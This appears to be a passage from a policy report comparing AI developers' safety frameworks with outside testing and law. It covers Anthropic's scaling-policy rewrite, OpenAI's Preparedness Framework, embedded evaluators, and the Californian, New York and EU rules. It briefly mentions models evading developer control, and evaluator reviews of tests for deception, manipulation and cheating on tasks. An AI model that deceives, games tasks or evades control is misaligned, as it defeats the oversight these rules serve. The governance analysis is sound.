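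In August, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, but it does not appear to have published a new version by late November. These reviews therefore still rely on the April 2025 version, which defines the capability thresholds and the Safety Advisory Group's powers but has no standard for the safeguards that a Critical model needs.

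## How firmly developers are bound by company policy, outside testers and law

OpenAI wrote the framework it applied to Astra and can rewrite it at any time, as other developers can with their own policies. A company keeps a promise about dangerous models if breaking it would bring consequences it isn't willing to accept, such as public embarrassment, a critical report from an outside tester, or a fine.

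### Anthropic's rules before 2026

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model only if the model was well below every capability threshold or the company had already put the required safeguards in place. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

Under the policy, if safeguards were late, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as sending some questions to a weaker model. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where the weakness was in security, delete its weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

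Rules this specific would have let outsiders recognise a breach, but the upper levels were largely undefined. Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 protections it expected more dangerous models to need, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

Anthropic also changed its rules when they were about to apply. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. In March 2025, less than two months before it first used its ASL-3 protections, it dropped the commitment to define each level's tests in advance. Version 2.2 then narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it. The new version did not require protection against theft by any employee with access to the systems that process model weights, whereas the previous version had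 excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's refusals, not from a few employees stealing the model. That argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when Anthropic did not yet have to meet the standard.

### The February 2026 rewrite

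Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also replaces many preset requirements with Risk Reports, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model past a threshold | Required safeguards, or equivalent temporary measures, come first | At least ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, and an overall argument about risk |
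| If safeguards are not ready | Withdraw the model and pause comparable training | No general duty to pause |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | A minimum requirement at the highest AI-research threshold | A recommendation to the industry |
| Reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports with each release | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Goals for future safeguards | Safety levels, partly undefined | A public roadmap that Anthropic can revise |

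Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The argument that a careful company would increase the overall risk by stopping depends on how the other companies respond. Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 7.8%. If one stops and the others don't change, the combined risk falls to about 5.9%. Stopping increases the combined risk only if it raises the chance for each of the other three from 2% to more than about 2.7%. That might happen if they lose the benefit of the careful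 company's research or no longer feel pressure to match its standards. Nobody has measured this effect, and the company making the argument has a financial interest in continuing.

Williams and Freund report a second justification. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason to avoid it. The new policy weakens this incentive because the company can now admit that a risk is high without having to stop.

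### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if necessary. Williams and Freund describe how, when Anthropic removed the commitment in 2026, some of these people complained that the company had made it look more binding than it was.

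Anthropic can cite a footnote in version 2.2 that allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The original 2023 policy had a much narrower exception, for an extreme emergency such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, which Anthropic broadened in 2024. Someone who relied on the 2023 version therefore has a stronger complaint than someone who read all of the 2025 version. But the exception was in a footnote while the promise was in the opening lines, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression this gave.

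Williams and Freund, giving their own views and not GovAI's, at first reacted negatively to the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They thought that if Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time, it could pause and fall behind, use its exception and argue that it added little to the risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option. They also welcomed the Risk Reports, particularly because they cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

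They were still seriously concerned that, without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now weaken them without adding new reporting. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to redact. They suggested firmer commitments that would add little burden, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability level.

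They prefer the third option partly because they believe Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. OpenAI's experience later in 2026 suggests that developers can manage short pauses, at least. It stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks in the summer and for eleven days in September, and still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But building defences against theft by a hostile state could take far longer, so these pauses don't show that Anthropic could have kept its original promise.

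Anthropic revised version 3 four times in its first five months. Some changes strengthened outside control. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses. In July, Anthropic reduced openness inside the company. It had promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version.

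The change to the novel-weapons threshold in May is harder to judge. In February, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the May wording, it must be able to replace the scarce specialists such a team would need. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which it believed could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced attackers but could not replace a specialist. The model might therefore have met the old condition on how much help it gave. However, the old threshold covered only weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons about as damaging. The revision raised the level of help required but covered more weapons, so it was not simply a way to clear the model for release.

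### What a company may do when a rival is less careful

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules for responding to competitors. Some let a company do less than it promised, while others require it to do more.

| Policy | When the rule applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
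| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under certain conditions |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Anthropic, version 3 | All rivals with highly capable models have strong safeguards | It will delay until it matches them |

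"Highly capable" here means past Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic's list does not include the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards. The policy does not oblige the company to delay in that case, although an April revision clarifies that it may. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay a release while it does so.

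Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when the company published it, but its conditions are stricter than the headlines might suggest. To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and share information showing that its own safeguards remain more protective. OpenAI could therefore lower its safeguards most of the way to those of its least careful rival, but not below them.

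A rival's lax release could also influence OpenAI's decision without OpenAI formally using the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce this publicly each time.

### What outside testers can see and publish

OpenAI's framework leaves outside testing largely to the company's discretion. If OpenAI decides that a model needs deeper testing, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". Outside experts can also advise the Safety Advisory Group if it asks them to.

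In the autumn of 2026, both companies began giving some testers access to their internal work as well as their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

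Even a tester with extensive access may be unable to show the public its evidence. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of the company's research pace, so readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants in a pilot that will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

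Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's internal alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. The review could reveal weaknesses in OpenAI's evidence that a test of the finished model would miss, but it will not assess whether the company was right to release a particular model.

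Several researchers thought the pilot fell well short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without being approved by the company in advance. Assessors may not know what to ask for until an employee mentions it, and employees with doubts about a release may not want to raise them through the company.

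OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but agreed that the pilot did not fulfil the September pledge.

The right to ask for a delay can be useful when a report describes a way past a model's safeguards, because publishing it before the fix would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. The case for delay is weaker when a report criticises a decision. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart, so even a short delay could hold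 back a report on one model until its successor is about to replace it.

Anthropic's rules for external reviews of Risk Reports give reviewers more freedom to publish. Reviewers see the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. They must protect confidential information, but can otherwise publish any concerns, including criticism of the redactions. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the organisation's survival should not depend entirely on work from AI developers.

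Anthropic must arrange an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and redacts so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions, or when the Trust asks for one. It is unclear whether the first condition now applies, because Anthropic says it has met the automated-research threshold as a company but that its newest model has not. Its separate plan for companies past the threshold includes outside review, so refusing one now would be hard to defend.

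Unlike these testers, the UK AI Security Institute is part of a government. It tests models with the companies' agreement, sometimes with safeguards turned off, and can bring concerns directly to ministers. But the British government set it up in 2023 without regulatory powers, so it cannot demand access to a model or order a company to hold one back.

None of the other testers can stop a release either. At OpenAI, their evidence goes to the people who make the decision. At Anthropic, reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, but by then the chief executive has already approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish the outside review before the board's. For now, a tester's strongest option is to publish a finding that makes a release embarrassing, but it may then worry that it won't be invited back.

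### California and New York

Williams and Freund note that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on the company frameworks. These laws make some voluntary practices mandatory but let the companies choose most of the tests and thresholds.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must explain in the framework how they set and assess their capability thresholds, but the law does not set the thresholds itself.

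The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition might therefore exclude an attack by a hacker who used a model as an assistant, even if it caused more than $1 billion in damage.

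When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, by default every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Act protects employees who report serious dangers. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the Act gives nobody the power to block a release.

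OpenAI and Anthropic each have two safety documents, and the legal duty to follow a framework does not apply equally to both. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the one California law requires, and Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework contains practices that go beyond legal requirements, including the promise to halt development of a Critical model until suitable safeguards exist. A company that broke a promise found only in its voluntary policy would not automatically break the law. It could still get into legal trouble if it lied about what it had done, because the California law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

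The law makes a company follow its own rules, so much can depend on how those rules are worded, as an early dispute showed. In February 2026, before OpenAI published its separate legal document, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of violating the Act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as High in cyber capability, without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI denied this and argued that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy. The framework supports both readings to some extent, because it mentions long-range autonomy where it describes the risk but not where it lists the safeguards. OpenAI could therefore argue that its rules required less than they appeared to.

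New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The act closely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety practices and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and the attorney general may seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

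The version New York's legislature passed earlier in 2025 came closer to a legal release gate. It would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor's agreement with the legislature removed that prohibition.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer powerful general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model falls into this group by default if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

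The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

A company that follows the code has to address every danger on the code's list, even those its own policy omits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no manipulation category, for example, and Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold, but the code covers both. A company can still choose a light approach, as OpenAI does by meeting the manipulation requirement mainly with an argument for monitoring after release.

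The code goes further than the American laws on testing and release. Signatories define risk tiers and decide in advance which risks they will accept. They must use qualified independent evaluators for the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. They give the Commission a report on each model by its release, and must not proceed if they judge the risk unacceptable.

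Under its governance framework, OpenAI will not release a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. If it releases the model, it records why the risk is acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. It decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It may skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model is about as safe as an earlier one. OpenAI reviews the whole framework at least once a year and publishes material changes within 30 days.

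OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable, but the Commission can challenge the decision. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are the strongest outside powers over a release in any of the three places, although they usually apply after a model is on sale.

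### Too weak or too burdensome

Positions taken by Anthropic and OpenAI support critics who say current law is insufficient. Anthropic's policy states that the best way to carry out its recommendations would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether each argument is good enough. Neither California nor New York has such a body. OpenAI has called for public institutions to conduct evaluations before release. Both positions also fit the companies' interests, since a rule that applied to everyone would remove the disadvantage of being careful alone.

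Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less to get stronger regulation than its own reasoning calls for. In their view, if the company cannot keep its promises because its rivals might not make the same ones, it should push much harder for a law that binds all of them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has said that sufficient regulation does not look likely. After METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic, some people in the field also called for new rules against AI that builds its successors, according to NPR.

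Other critics think the laws already go too far. Meta refused to sign the European code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and said other parts would harm innovation. In the United States, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order's supporters argue that companies cannot reasonably follow different rules in every state.

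The argument about conflicting rules is stronger than the argument about cost. California and New York exempt smaller companies from their main duties, and large developers already do much of the required work. But different definitions and deadlines can add paperwork without making a model safer. OpenAI must already report under two systems. New York will add a third in 2027, and other states could follow.

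The laws can also miss models they are meant to cover, because they identify powerful models partly by the computing power used to train them. As training methods improve, a developer can build an equally dangerous model with less computing power and stay below the legal threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such threshold, so in this respect the voluntary policy covers more than the law.

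### Which duties someone can enforce

Most of the enforceable duties require developers to disclose information and follow a published process. Developers have much more discretion over the promises that would determine whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

| Promise or duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | California's attorney general |
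| Report serious incidents | California and the European Commission, with New York to follow in 2027 |
| Assess and reduce the four European risks | The European Commission, through the AI Act |
| Withhold a model whose risk is unacceptable | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in Europe; elsewhere it is mainly the company's decision |
| Keep voluntary promises that go beyond the legal frameworks | Nobody directly, though false statements about them can be illegal |
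| Give outside testers the access a chief executive promised | Nobody, beyond whatever the testers' contracts provide |

The size of the possible fines also affects how much the legal duties matter. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The European maximum would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. California's attorney general has had these powers for less than a year and the Commission for only four months, so companies have had little chance to learn how strictly either will use them.
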